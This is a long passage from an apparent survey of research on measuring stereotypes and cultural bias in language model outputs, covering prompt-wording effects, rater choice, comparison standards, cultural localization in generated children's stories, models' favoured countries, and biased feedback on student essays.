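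Answers can differ between wordings for reasons other than the wording. Models sometimes change their answer even to an identical prompt at temperature 0, because tiny rounding differences in the computation can change a close decision. To measure this, the researchers repeated one prompt three times for 320 of the combinations, and 6.3% of the answers changed. With three different wordings, an average of 10.5% changed. The difference, about 4 percentage points, is the fair estimate of the effect of wording. When the researchers allowed for having tested only eight models, the uncertainty around this difference included zero, so they do not claim that wording matters for every model.

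Each model's overall score, the share of statements it endorsed, also changed with the wording of the question. The gap between the highest and lowest scores across the five wordings was 5 points for GPT-OSS 20B and 14 points for Llama 3 70B. The ranking of the models changed little under four of the wordings. Under the fifth, "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?", 14.3% of the pairs of models were in a different order from the combined results.

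**Task format.** The researchers also turned the 200 statements into tasks in four formats, three of them modelled on BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. In nine of the 28 possible pairings of the eight models, the model that was less biased in one format was more biased in another. For example, GPT-5.4 chose the stereotyped answer 6.75 points less often than Llama 3 70B in the BBQ format, but 24 points more often in the CrowS-Pairs format.

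Five of the nine reversals are statistically clear. Two others disappear if differences of up to two points count as ties. The formats are imitations of the original tests, and reviewers found serious faults in 17 of the 200 converted items they checked. Removing these 17 items left all nine reversals in place, but nobody checked the other 600.

The formats may also measure different things. In the CrowS-Pairs format, the model chooses the more natural and plausible of two sentences, and it can recognise a familiar stereotype as natural without endorsing it. This reading is supported by a further experiment in which the models had to give both a choice and a short explanation, and three language models judged whether each explanation endorsed the stereotype. Choice and explanation conflicted in 34.2% of 7,959 responses. In 31.2% of all responses, the model chose the stereotyped option but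 did not endorse it in the explanation, while the opposite happened in 3.0%. The BBQ format also no longer included its "unknown" option, so the model had to choose someone.

The researchers then asked how an auditor should allocate 200 responses per model. They used three sampling methods, drawing 10,000 samples from the existing responses with each, and compared the samples' scores with the average over all 360 templates that had a clear choice of answer.

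| How the 200 responses were chosen | Average error (percentage points) | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template with all 200 statements | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| All 18 conditions, in nearly equal numbers | 1.75 | 5.5% |

Adding templates cancels out their effects on the score, because some push it up and others push it down. Adding statements does not, because a template that makes models agree more often does so for many statements at once. With the same 200 responses, the error was 6.28 points with four conditions and 3.80 with nine. With only one template, the average error was more than 51 points in 2.5% of the draws.

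The comparison figure is an average over conditions that the researchers chose and weighted equally, not a true level of bias. If real users rarely ask in an indignant tone, an average that gives that tone less weight would be more relevant. The experiment shows that a broad sample represents the full set of prompts well, but it does not show that the full set represents ordinary use.

In the study of pupils' essays, the auditor should vary the wording, the subject, the pupil's age and the way the name appears, rather than rely on one request such as "Give feedback on this essay by Maria." Every group and model should get the same combinations, and a random selection of them is enough. Repeating some prompts exactly shows how much variation is due to chance, and models with nearly equal scores should count as tied. *BiAxisBias* tested choices rather than free writing, but there is no reason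 to expect free writing to depend less on the prompt. Lutz and colleagues found large changes in models' self-descriptions when a surname replaced a label.

### Who judges the texts

Many measurements depend on someone judging whether a text is hostile, condescending or stereotyped. Wallach and her co-authors compare three kinds of human coders. Sociolinguists are good at recognising patterns in language, and members of the group the text is about have experience that others lack. Crowd workers are the cheapest but may need more training.

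The choice of raters can decide the result. Suppose 100 people rate a comment, and ten of them belong to the group it describes. Eight of these ten find it insulting, as do 18 of the other 90. A majority vote classes the comment as harmless because only 26% of the panel finds it insulting, although most of the group's members do. This will often happen with small minorities when the panel's makeup matches the population's. Researchers can avoid it by recruiting more members of the group and reporting their ratings separately.

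*StereoTales* used raters only from Britain. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI recruited raters from many countries to check a language model that judged whether pairs of answers reinforced a stereotype. They balanced the panel by gender for questions about gender and by race for questions about race. The model's ratings correlated strongly with the average human rating for gender but less strongly for race, so a model judge that is adequate for one kind of stereotype can be doubtful for another. Correlation with the average rating also does not show whether Black and White raters agreed with each other.

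How often people agree depends heavily on what they are judging. In *BiAxisBias*, two people coded the models' explanations, first with five labels (endorsement, qualified endorsement, neutral analysis, denial and refusal) and then with the labels reduced to two.

| Sample | Agreement with five labels | Agreement with two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mixed responses | 72.9% (kappa 0.60) | 94.5% (kappa 0.79) |
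| 80 difficult responses | 48.7% (kappa 0.37) | 84.4% (kappa 0.60) |

The figures for two labels leave out responses that either person found impossible to classify, which makes agreement look higher than it was. Even so, the table shows that people can broadly agree on whether a text endorses a stereotype while often disagreeing about how strongly it does. A study that reports agreement only on easy cases gives little assurance about subtle ones, which are the most common kind in the output of current models.

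Liu and colleagues compared their automatic tone labels with human labels for 200 sentences and found 83.5% agreement. Three of the researchers had assigned the human labels by discussing each sentence until they agreed. Discussion probably improves the labels, but the final labels don't show how often the three would have disagreed on their own.

Researchers often use language models as judges to save time. Eloundou and her co-authors also wanted fewer people to see users' private conversations. But a judge may favour its own output. The three judges in *BiAxisBias* were also among the eight models tested, so Gan and colleagues repeated the analysis without letting any model judge itself. The rate of conflict between choice and explanation fell only from 34.2% to 33.4%. This rules out one source of error, but only a comparison with people can reveal a bias that all the judges share, such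 as the tendency of models to rate texts with names associated with Black people as more aggressive.

### Four standards of comparison

Judges who all agree on what a text contains may still disagree about whether it is biased, because that depends on the standard of comparison. Suppose a model writes 1,000 bedtime stories about an engineer, 500 for parents of daughters and 500 for parents of sons. The engineer is a woman in 225 of the stories for daughters and 75 of those for sons, or 30% overall. These numbers and the comparison figures in the table are invented.

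| Standard | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% women | 20 points too few women |
| Population figures | 16% of the country's engineers are women | 14 points too many women |
| Human writing | 30% of engineers in published children's stories are women | No difference |
| Contrasting prompt | 45% for daughters, 15% for sons | A gap of 30 points |

The sample is too large for chance to explain these differences. Depending on the comparison, the same stories contain too few women, too many, or the usual number. A fourth comparison shows that they also treat girls and boys very differently, which the other three do not reveal.

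*Equal shares* suit questions about what a text presents as possible, as in stories for children. The standard is simple for two genders but becomes arbitrary with many groups, since equal shares for five racial categories and for 200 countries lead to different demands. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, use this standard in a measure they call neutrality:

neutrality = average over occupations of |share of men − share of women|

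A score of 0 means every occupation has as many men as women. A model that exactly matched the workforce would score badly, because real occupations are rarely evenly split.

*Population figures* suit texts that claim to describe reality, such as a simulated survey. Using them requires choosing a country and year, and a model whose output matches them will reproduce existing inequalities.

Comparing a model's text with human writing shows whether the model exaggerates or reduces the patterns in its sources. The result depends on whose writing is used, so novels from 1950 and picture books from 2025 would give different results. A pattern that matches human writing is not necessarily fair.

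A *contrasting prompt* changes only the group, so it shows that this change caused the difference in the answers. The method needs no outside data. Eloundou and her co-authors used it to test whether ChatGPT's answers depend on the user's name. Because answers also vary by chance, they subtracted the share of pairs that went against the stereotype from the share that fit it. If ChatGPT advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor in 3% of pairs, and does the reverse in 2%, the net rate is 1%.

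This standard cannot detect a bias that affects every version equally. If every engineer in the stories were a man, whether the story was for a daughter or a son, the gap would be zero. Changing only the name also misses differences in how people write, as Eloundou and her co-authors acknowledge.

A contrasting prompt suits comments on pupils' essays, because two pupils who hand in the same essay should get equally useful advice. Equal shares would be a poor standard for the advice, since pupils who write different essays need different comments. For a collection of lesson plans, the main question may be who is missing, and answering it requires an outside comparison.

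### Do test prompts resemble real use?

People rarely ask a chatbot whether it agrees with a list of stereotypes, so Lum and her co-authors tested whether short, artificial tests of bias predict how models behave in more ordinary tasks. They used seven older models (three versions of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM). The short tests involved completing phrases like "accountant is" or working out whom a pronoun refers to. The ordinary tasks were writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for learners of English, and each task covered 40 occupations.

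Among the Llama 2 models, the one with 13 billion parameters was the least biased on all three measures in the short tests. In the ordinary tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons. Picking one of the three models at random would identify the least biased one in three of nine comparisons on average. The results for the Flan-PaLM models were similar. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between short-test scores and bias in ordinary tasks, but these results do not support choosing a model by its short-test score. Results also differed between the ordinary tasks, so low bias in bedtime stories is weak evidence of low bias in language exercises.

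Lum and her co-authors wrote their prompts themselves and note that real requests would be better. *IssueBench* (2025), which measures political slant in writing assistance, builds its prompts from such requests. It takes 3,916 templates and 212 political issues from five collections of real conversations, frames each issue in three ways, and combines every template with every framed issue to make 2,490,576 prompts. Researchers could do the same for social groups by collecting real requests for stories or feedback and changing who they are about.

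Eloundou and her co-authors replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations with different user names. They tested six OpenAI models, all from 2024 or earlier. Across random English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of response pairs. But for requests to write a story, it was above 2% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. The rate stayed below 1% for the other models on every type of task. Averaging over all conversations can therefore hide a problem in the most open-ended tasks, while testing only stories will exaggerate how often users encounter it.

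This is the strongest evidence so far about ordinary use, but it has gaps. The 66 types of task cover only about a third of the prompts. The researchers could replay only the first message of each conversation, because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next. OpenAI also studied its own products using private data, so outsiders cannot check these results, though they can apply the method to other conversations.

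*DyMT-ESB* (2026) extends testing beyond a single message by generating each follow-up question from the model's previous answer. This can detect bias that first appears late in a conversation or returns after disappearing. However, the follow-up questions come from a program rather than from real messages.

Public logs are an alternative to a company's private data. Liu and colleagues compared their results with 4,079 Chinese exchanges from WildChat, a public collection, and found similar differences between "we" and "they". They call this evidence exploratory. The assistant in those conversations was ChatGPT, so the logs can't be used to confirm how the ten Chinese models behave with users. People also choose what to ask about, and someone who writes about "them" may already be complaining. Researchers can learn from logs which requests are common and what answers people received, but to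 find out whether the group affected the answers, they still have to replay the requests with the group changed.

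## Cultural content in stories and answers

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of adapting a story to a culture. Templated localization changes names, foods and places but keeps the plot the same. In the paper's example, a boy gets too much change in a shop and returns it. In the version for American children, he is called Mark, has been to baseball practice and buys a sandwich. In the version for Indian children, he is called Biren, has been to cricket practice and buys a samosa. In holistic localization, the culture also shapes the plot, the setting or the values. The paper's Indian example is about a driver who has spent 45 minutes in Mumbai's traffic, finds a bag that a passenger left behind and turns round to return it.

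Templated localization is sometimes what people want. For example, a teacher adapting a maths problem may only need to change dollars to rupees. But if models write all their stories this way, children everywhere will get the same plots and morals, and anyone who counts cultural references will overestimate how well the models can write about a culture.

### Masking the words that identify a country

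Bhatt and colleagues had five models write children's stories in English on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for 193 nationalities. Most of the topics came from research on how values differ between countries. Each model wrote five stories per prompt, for a total of 120,625 stories per model.

The researchers first scored how strongly each word was associated with each nationality, using normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For a word w and a nationality c, the standard formula is:

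NPMI(w, c) = log[p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c))] / −log p(w, c)

Here p(w) is the share of all words in the stories that are w, p(c) is the share that are in stories for c, and p(w, c) is the share that are w and in stories for c. The fraction in the square brackets is the lift, the measure used earlier for characters' traits. The score is 0 if w is as common in stories for c as in all the others, positive if it is more common, and at most 1.

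In an invented collection of a million words, 10,000 are in stories for Indian children. The table shows four words from it.

| Word | Uses in all stories | Uses in Indian stories | Lift | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjun | 40 | 40 | 100 | 0.45 |
| cricket | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.40 |
| a misspelling | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.33 |
| friend | 2,000 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

The misspelling would rank as high as "Arjun" if words were ranked by lift alone. Dividing by −log p(w, c) lowers the scores of rare words and puts the misspelling below "cricket".

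The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise the nationality from the full story. On GPT-4o mini's stories, the classifier's F1 score was 0.97, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.005. They gradually masked the top-scoring words for each nationality until the classifier did no better than guessing. This took between 9% and 17% of the vocabulary, depending on the model. Masking random words instead lowered the score more slowly.

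Finally, they measured how similar the masked stories were. One of their measures divides the number of four-word sequences that occur in both stories by the number that occur in either. "A boy named Arjun played cricket after school" and "A boy named Timmy played baseball after school" have no such sequence in common. With the names and sports masked, all five sequences match, so the similarity rises from 0 to 100%. The table shows the averages for stories on the same topic:

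| Model | Vocabulary masked | Different nationalities, before masking | Different nationalities, after masking | Same nationality, after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 3.8% |

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly insert cultural words into a shared template. The rise in similarity after masking is weak evidence for this, because masking almost guarantees it. Masking replaces words that differ between countries with the same symbol, so even stories with unrelated plots become more alike if both contain "a boy named" and a local name. Masking random words made stories for different nationalities less alike, but this is an unfair comparison because random masking also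 breaks up phrases the stories shared.

The similarities are also very low. After masking, about 98% of the four-word sequences in two GPT-4o mini stories still differed. But the model also words its stories differently each time it writes for the same nationality, so the last two columns of the table give a more useful comparison. Stories for different nationalities were 71% to 89% as similar as stories for the same one. Nationality therefore had only a modest effect on the wording left after masking.

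It did have some effect, though, which the classifier didn't detect. The researchers had trained it on complete stories, so it had probably learned to rely on names and foods. A classifier trained on masked stories might still recognise many nationalities. The 9% to 17% figure also refers to distinct words, many of them rare, so it doesn't measure how much of the text the researchers masked.

The main weakness is that exact wording is a poor measure of plot. The phrase "There lived a young boy named", followed by a masked name, occurred in stories for all 193 nationalities, but a story with any plot could open that way. Two stories with the same plot in different words would count as unrelated. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may produce more varied plots.

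The researchers also compared the masked words with a published list of stereotypes that people had rated for offensiveness. In GPT-4o mini's stories, words for 61 countries matched the list, and the average rating was on the offensive side for 19 of them, mainly in Africa and West Asia. These averages are based on very few words, since less than 2% of the masked words matched even for Australia, which had the highest share. The matches include "violent" for Syria and "beggar" for Bangladesh, but as with marked words, someone would have to read the stories to find out whether they insult anyone.

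### The same plot in many countries

A reader can recognise a shared plot even when two stories have no sentence in common. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories. Rettberg closely read the American, Norwegian, Israeli and Palestinian stories and sampled many of the others.

In the typical American story, a woman returns from the big city to her small home town, finds that people have lost touch with their history, organises a community event and decides to stay. In the Norwegian stories, a village girl meets a forest spirit who warns her that people and nature are out of balance, and she often solves the problem by bringing the village together. In a story for Ghana, young people have forgotten their traditions because of their smartphones, until the main character organises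 a festival with traditional dances. Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 were titled "The Whispering Pines", and 23 of the American titles began with "The Last Train".

The Norwegian stories contain plenty of fjords, but their plot is almost the opposite of the one in the country's best-known folktales, where Askeladden leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back. GPT-4o mini's plot is closer to that of Hallmark's American television films. According to a *New York Times* analysis that Rettberg and Wigers cite, the heroine returns to her home town in 40% of 424 such films. Similar material in the training data could explain the plot, but OpenAI has not published enough about that data to check.

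Stories about places in conflict mostly follow the same pattern. The Palestinian stories include soldiers and occupation, while the opponents in the Israeli ones tend to be vague figures, such as property developers. In both, the characters usually respond with festivals, art or storytelling. Rettberg and Wigers think this is probably because the model tends towards whatever is most typical of its training texts, and because its developers deliberately keep violence out by filtering those texts and later training the model to avoid such content. They also argue that the model portrays most countries as an outsider would, which fits the earlier concern that large models mix too many sources to represent any one community's perspective.

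This evidence about plot is more direct than matching phrases, but it comes from one model and largely from one person's reading, and Rettberg and Wigers did not count how many of the 11,800 stories follow the plot. They also leave open whether their prompt caused the similarity. They requested a "potential" Norwegian story, for example, and without the word "potential" the model usually wrote in the country's own language. Stories in those languages might have had different plots. Neither study included stories that people wrote from the same prompts, as the study of animal stories did, so we don't know how much human plots would have varied.

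### What readers in India found wrong

People who know a place also notice mistakes that an outsider would miss. For Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, 24 people in India first read stories by GPT-4 about the regions they came from. The researchers sorted their objections into seven categories:

| Category | Example from the stories |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken, against religious custom |
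| Unlikely scenario | A whole city puts up decorations for one wedding |
| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee |
| Oversimplification | A story about a wedding in Kolkata uses the general word "rangoli" for floor art that people there call "alpana" |
| Factual error | There is a desert at the edge of Jodhpur |
| Linguistic error | A character calls her aunt "Phuphaji", a word for an uncle |
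| Logical error | A conductor sells tickets on a school bus |

Clichés are the hardest to define because they can be true. Many people in South India do drink filter coffee, for example. One participant described the overall impression as "I would say the writer is not from India." The stories also explain things that local readers already know. One describes dalma, a traditional dish from Odisha, as "lentil curry with vegetables", which makes it seem foreign in a story about the people who eat it. This is another example of markedness, because the default reader is assumed to be an outsider.

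For the main study, 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages each read five stories about the place they knew best. The stories were in English or one of 13 Indian languages. The readers marked 2,925 problems in 540 stories, an average of 5.4 per story, and found at least one in 88% of the stories.

The 88% figure covers all seven categories, including spelling and grammar. English stories contained only 0.8 cultural inaccuracies on average. Stories in languages with little training text, such as Odia and Sindhi, had four times as many problems in total as English stories, but only 0.4 cultural inaccuracies on average. Most of their problems were linguistic, and they mentioned fewer cultural details that could be wrong.

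The same trade-off affects the comparison between models. The researchers used GPT-4 to count references to culturally specific things, such as foods, clothes and rituals:

| Model | Problems per story | Cultural references per story | References that were wrong | Relatability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
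| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest problems per story, but it also mentioned the fewest cultural details. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned nearly twice as many and got a smaller share of them wrong. Stories about places with fewer than 100,000 people contained about one more problem than stories about cities of over a million, probably because the web has less text about small places.

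Each reader received a separate set of five stories, so apparently only one person judged each story, and we can't tell how often two people from the same town would have agreed. The readers also knew they were looking for mistakes, and they had no human-written stories for comparison. This comparison matters because an author from Delhi writing about a village in Manipur would make mistakes too. Some of the prompts also invited clichés, for example by asking for a story about a tourist who learns a family's unfamiliar traditions.

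Bhagat and colleagues then turned the problems into 1,683 questions to test whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. One story placed a statue of the Manipuri hero Paona Brajabashi at the Polo Ground, so one question was where the statue is. On average, the six models correctly answered 77% of the English questions and 60% of those in Indian languages. They did about as well on questions based on their own mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, correctly answered 87% of the English questions based on its own stories.

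These scores overstate the models' knowledge somewhat, because 43% of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, which a model can get right by guessing. Still, the models often got a detail wrong in a story but answered correctly when asked about it directly. Having a model check the cultural details in its own draft might therefore help, though the study did not test this.

### Bedtime stories for different nationalities

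In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave language models requests that parents might make, such as "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." They varied the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion, and collected 5,531 English stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral, all from 2024 or earlier. Two people recorded the main character's traits and the setting in 1,000 of the stories, and GPT-4o did the same for the rest.

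Stories for parents of a given nationality were often set in a single famous landscape. Stories for Egyptian parents took place in a desert 61% of the time, although most Egyptians live along the Nile, and stories for parents from Tajikistan took place in the mountains 99% of the time. When the prompt gave an ethnicity, 74% of the stories for White parents took place in magical or imaginary places, compared with 21% for Asian parents and 9% for Middle Eastern parents. Stories for parents who were not White were more often set in a landscape associated with the family's origins.

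Muthukumarana and colleagues propose that if a prompt doesn't mention a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically limit the roles and activities in the story. This standard would also work for nationality. If an Egyptian parent doesn't mention deserts, most of the stories should not feature one. But some parents name their nationality because they want a story about their country, so a good test would also include prompts in which the parent says whether they want this.

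Some patterns that look like stereotypes are typical of bedtime stories in general. For example, 88% of the stories for Chinese parents were set in a village, but so were 78% of those for German parents.

The main characters' traits differed too. The models mentioned heritage especially often for African American and Jewish characters, and wisdom for African, Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Stories for daughters contained 55% more descriptions of appearance than stories for sons, although physical traits made up only 13% of all traits.

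A classifier could also predict from a story's text whether it was for a parent from a developed or a developing country. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. Rooein and colleagues had removed only words such as "girl", "boy" and "child", so the classifier could still use names and landscapes. Its accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the plots differed.

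The study's results on settings by religion are unreliable. The published figures for Christian, Hindu and Muslim parents are identical to those for parents in general, fathers and mothers, which is almost certainly a copying error. Because all the stories are in English, the study also can't separate the effects of language from those of culture. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) extends this work to eight languages and systematically combines them with different cultures to separate the two effects.

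### Sameness within a group

Besides comparing groups, researchers can measure how much the stories about one group resemble each other. They convert each story into a list of numbers with a program that represents whole texts, in the same way that a word embedding represents a word. Then they calculate the cosine for every pair of stories about the group and take the average:

sameness = sum of the cosines of all pairs / number of pairs

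For n stories, there are n × (n − 1)/2 pairs. If three stories have pairwise cosines of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their sameness is 0.6. A higher value means the stories are more alike. Lee, Montgomery and Lai also compared groups by text similarity in their 2024 study of ChatGPT, described earlier.

Rooein and colleagues applied the method to their bedtime stories. The average similarity was 51.6%, and it hardly depended on the child's gender or the parent's role. Nationality made a bigger difference. Stories for Italian parents varied the most and stories for Sri Lankan parents the least, with a gap of 17% between them. All three models showed the same pattern.

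The result for Italy may come from how the researchers grouped the stories. Their percentages for settings imply there were about 720 Italian stories but only 135 Sri Lankan ones. About 6% of the Italian stories took place in deserts, which is odd for Italy. The Italian group may therefore include stories from prompts about various religions and ethnic groups, which would make it more varied for reasons unrelated to Italy. A fair comparison needs the same prompts and the same number of stories for each nationality.

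Bhatt and colleagues' study meets both conditions, with 625 stories per nationality from each model. But they report similarity within nationalities only as an average over all 193, so their results don't show which countries get the most repetitive stories. Bhagat and colleagues mention earlier work of their own that found stories about richer countries had more distinctive details than stories about poorer ones. This is consistent with the result for Sri Lanka, but it measures how much a country's stories differ from those of other countries, not how much they differ from each other.

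Names also affect these scores. If a model calls nearly every Ghanaian hero Kofi, the stories will score as more similar even if their plots differ. Masking the names before calculating similarity would show how similar the stories are without them.

### Which countries models choose as examples

The studies described so far named a country or group in the prompt. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) let the model choose the country. They wrote 1,320 questions about topics such as food, dance, politics and family life, and translated them into 24 languages, for a total of 31,680. One question was which traditional dances exist "in region/place", and they instructed the model in the prompt to choose the place. They then used GPT-4o mini to identify the countries in each answer. In a check of 264 answers in four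 languages, it was right 98% of the time.

The researchers tested eight models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Magistral Small and Qwen3-Next 80B. The models most often chose a country where the language of the question is official, despite the paper's title. The share of such answers ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Japan stood out only among the remaining answers, where it was the most common choice for five models. The United States came first for two, and the two countries tied for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

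The result also depends on the language. Not counting Japanese, Japan came up more often than the United States in 12 languages and less often in 11, including Hindi, Korean and Swahili. Japan's lead over the United States was largest in English, where the models mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times in 10,560 answers. Japan is heavily overrepresented relative to its share of the world's population, which is about 1.5%. Japan was less prominent in answers about politics and history.

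A person who asks in Greek about traditional dances probably wants to hear about Greece, so it is often reasonable for a model to choose a country where people speak the language. Its choice among those countries can still be biased. In Portuguese, Brazil accounted for about 80% of such references, which roughly matches its share of Portuguese speakers. In French, France accounted for 78%, although only about a fifth of the world's French speakers live there.

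Models named a wider variety of countries in languages that are common on the web. The rank correlation between the number of countries named and the language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, was 0.84. In Assamese, 83% of the references were to countries where the language is official, compared with 31% in English. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) likewise found that the cultural context and quality of answers from small and medium-sized open models varied with the language of the question.

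To find out when the preference develops, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using only English questions. They measured how evenly each model distributed its answers with normalized entropy:

normalized entropy = −Σ p log p / log n

Here p is a country's share of the references, and n is the number of countries the model named. The result is 1 if the model names them all equally often and close to 0 if it nearly always names the same one.

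| Model | Countries named (base, final) | Normalized entropy (base, final) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 109, 174 | 0.78, 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 91, 160 | 0.81, 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95, 136 | 0.70, 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 102, 158 | 0.84, 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 88, 161 | 0.77, 0.71 |

The final versions of most models named more countries but concentrated more on a few, especially the United States and Japan. OLMo's developers also publish a version trained on example answers but not yet put through the later stages. In that version, entropy had already fallen to 0.63 for OLMo 2 7B and 0.65 for OLMo 2 32B, so the concentration seems to begin when the models learn from example answers.

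The entropy figures exaggerate the change because the formula divides by log n, where n is the number of different countries mentioned. If a model starts mentioning many more countries, but each only rarely, its score can fall even if its most common countries don't come up any more often. Without that division, entropy rises between the base and final versions in three of the 12 comparisons: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B. The mentions of Japan and the United States are better evidence, since they increased in every model family. Nobody has yet examined the example answers to see whether they often mention Japan.

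A model may mention a country often and still answer questions about it poorly. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) tests models on facts from Wikipedia articles in different languages, and models did better when the facts came from English articles or also existed in English. An automatic check marked GPT-5's answers wrong on 79 of 108 questions based on Japanese articles. The true number of errors is lower, because the check required an exact match and rejected some correct answers that spelled Japanese names differently.

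Models can also misjudge what people in Japan value. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) collected 840 answers from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini to personal dilemmas from people in ten countries, and compared them with a large international survey of values. On average, the advice put more weight on the individual, and less on family and community, than people in those countries do. The gap was largest for Nigeria. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey answers. The researchers attribute this to an outdated stereotype of Japanese tradition.

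### When people write with a model's help

Models can also influence what people write. Rettberg and Wigers cite a study by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, published in 2025, in which Indian participants' writing was closer to Western styles when they used AI suggestions than when they wrote without them. Unlike the studies of generated stories, this one examined text written by people.

Rettberg and Wigers had a similar experience with their own article. The journal ran it through an AI editing tool, which changed the spelling to American English, altered quotations and turned the surname "Pérez y Pérez" into "Pérez and Pérez". It also replaced "demonym", the word for a name like "Norwegian", with "denomination". Rettberg and Wigers could correct these changes because the tool had marked them. Suggestions that appear while someone is typing are harder to trace because the finished text doesn't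 show which words the writer would have chosen without them.

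## Feedback and scores given to students

Models also comment on finished writing. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) cites a US survey in which one in four teachers already used generative AI to assess students' work. Comments on essays are easier to test for bias than stories, because researchers can submit the same essay many times and change only the description of the student.

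### Thirteen prompts for every essay

For *Marked Pedagogies*, Mei Tan, Lena Phalen and Dorottya Demszky of Stanford University had four language models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 or 14 years old). Half were letters to a principal about whether the school should require community service. In the other half, students argued that a face-shaped hill on Mars is a natural landform. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024 or earlier.

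The basic prompt told the model to act as an English teacher and comment on particular passages in the way that best addressed the student's needs. Twelve other prompts each added one sentence, such as "The student is Asian" or "The student has a learning disability designation". Running all 13 prompts on 600 essays with four models produced 31,200 sets of comments.

The researchers then used the log-odds method to find marked words. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian students with White students, girls with boys, low achievers with high achievers, and unmotivated students with motivated ones. For English learners and students with a learning disability, they compared the comments with those from the basic prompt. A word had to pass the usual threshold, occur at least 30 times and be significant in more than one model. After removing words about the essay topics and merging near-synonyms,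 they kept the top 20 words for each description.

Finally, they read these words in context and coded them by hand. A word could show what a comment was about, how it judged the writing or how it addressed the student. The researchers discussed each word until they agreed. The table shows some of the words:

| Description | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| Low achiever | spelling, grammar, unclear, proofread | nuanced, compelling, exploring, depth |
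| English learner | verb, apostrophe, plural, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument |
| Learning disability | let's, easier, shorter, simpler | reasoning, analysis, argument, specific |
| Black | great, excellent, powerful, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | English, cultural, family, polished | evidence, claim, reasoning, counterargument |
| Asian | culture, respect, academic, mindful | evidence, claim, vague, counterargument |
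| Female | love, wonderful, empathy, consider | explain, specific, data, claim |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love, interesting | nuanced, structure, clarity, strengthen |

The models corrected English learners' grammar and spelling more and commented less on their arguments. They praised Black students more and encouraged them to write about their own experience. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, suggested explaining how community service could empower "young Black leaders". Comments to girls were more affectionate, such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" from Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o told an Asian student to capitalise "I" to show self-respect.

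The researchers conclude that the models assumed English learners and Black, Hispanic and Asian students had limited English. The word lists support this for English learners and partly for Hispanic students, but hardly for Black students. "Spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were less common in comments for Black students than in comments for White students. The lists for Black students better fit the researchers' other conclusion, that some groups got more praise and less criticism.

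Even that conclusion is based on word frequency, not a count of comments. The word "evidence" may be rarer because a student got fewer suggestions about evidence, or because the same suggestions came with more praise. Counting the comments about argument in each set would show which happened.

### How much the comments changed

The researchers measured the size of the shifts with a statistic called concentration, the percentage of words in a set of comments that belong to a group's list of 20. They left out common words and words about the essay topic, and adjusted for the essay's score and the student's real background.

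| Description | Concentration with the basic prompt | Change with this description | Change with the contrasting description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low achiever | 10.61% | +2.37 points | −4.25 (high achiever) |
| English learner | 4.91% | +3.83 | none tested |
| Learning disability | 3.26% | +3.33 | none tested |
| Black | 1.04% | +1.87 | +0.35 (White) |
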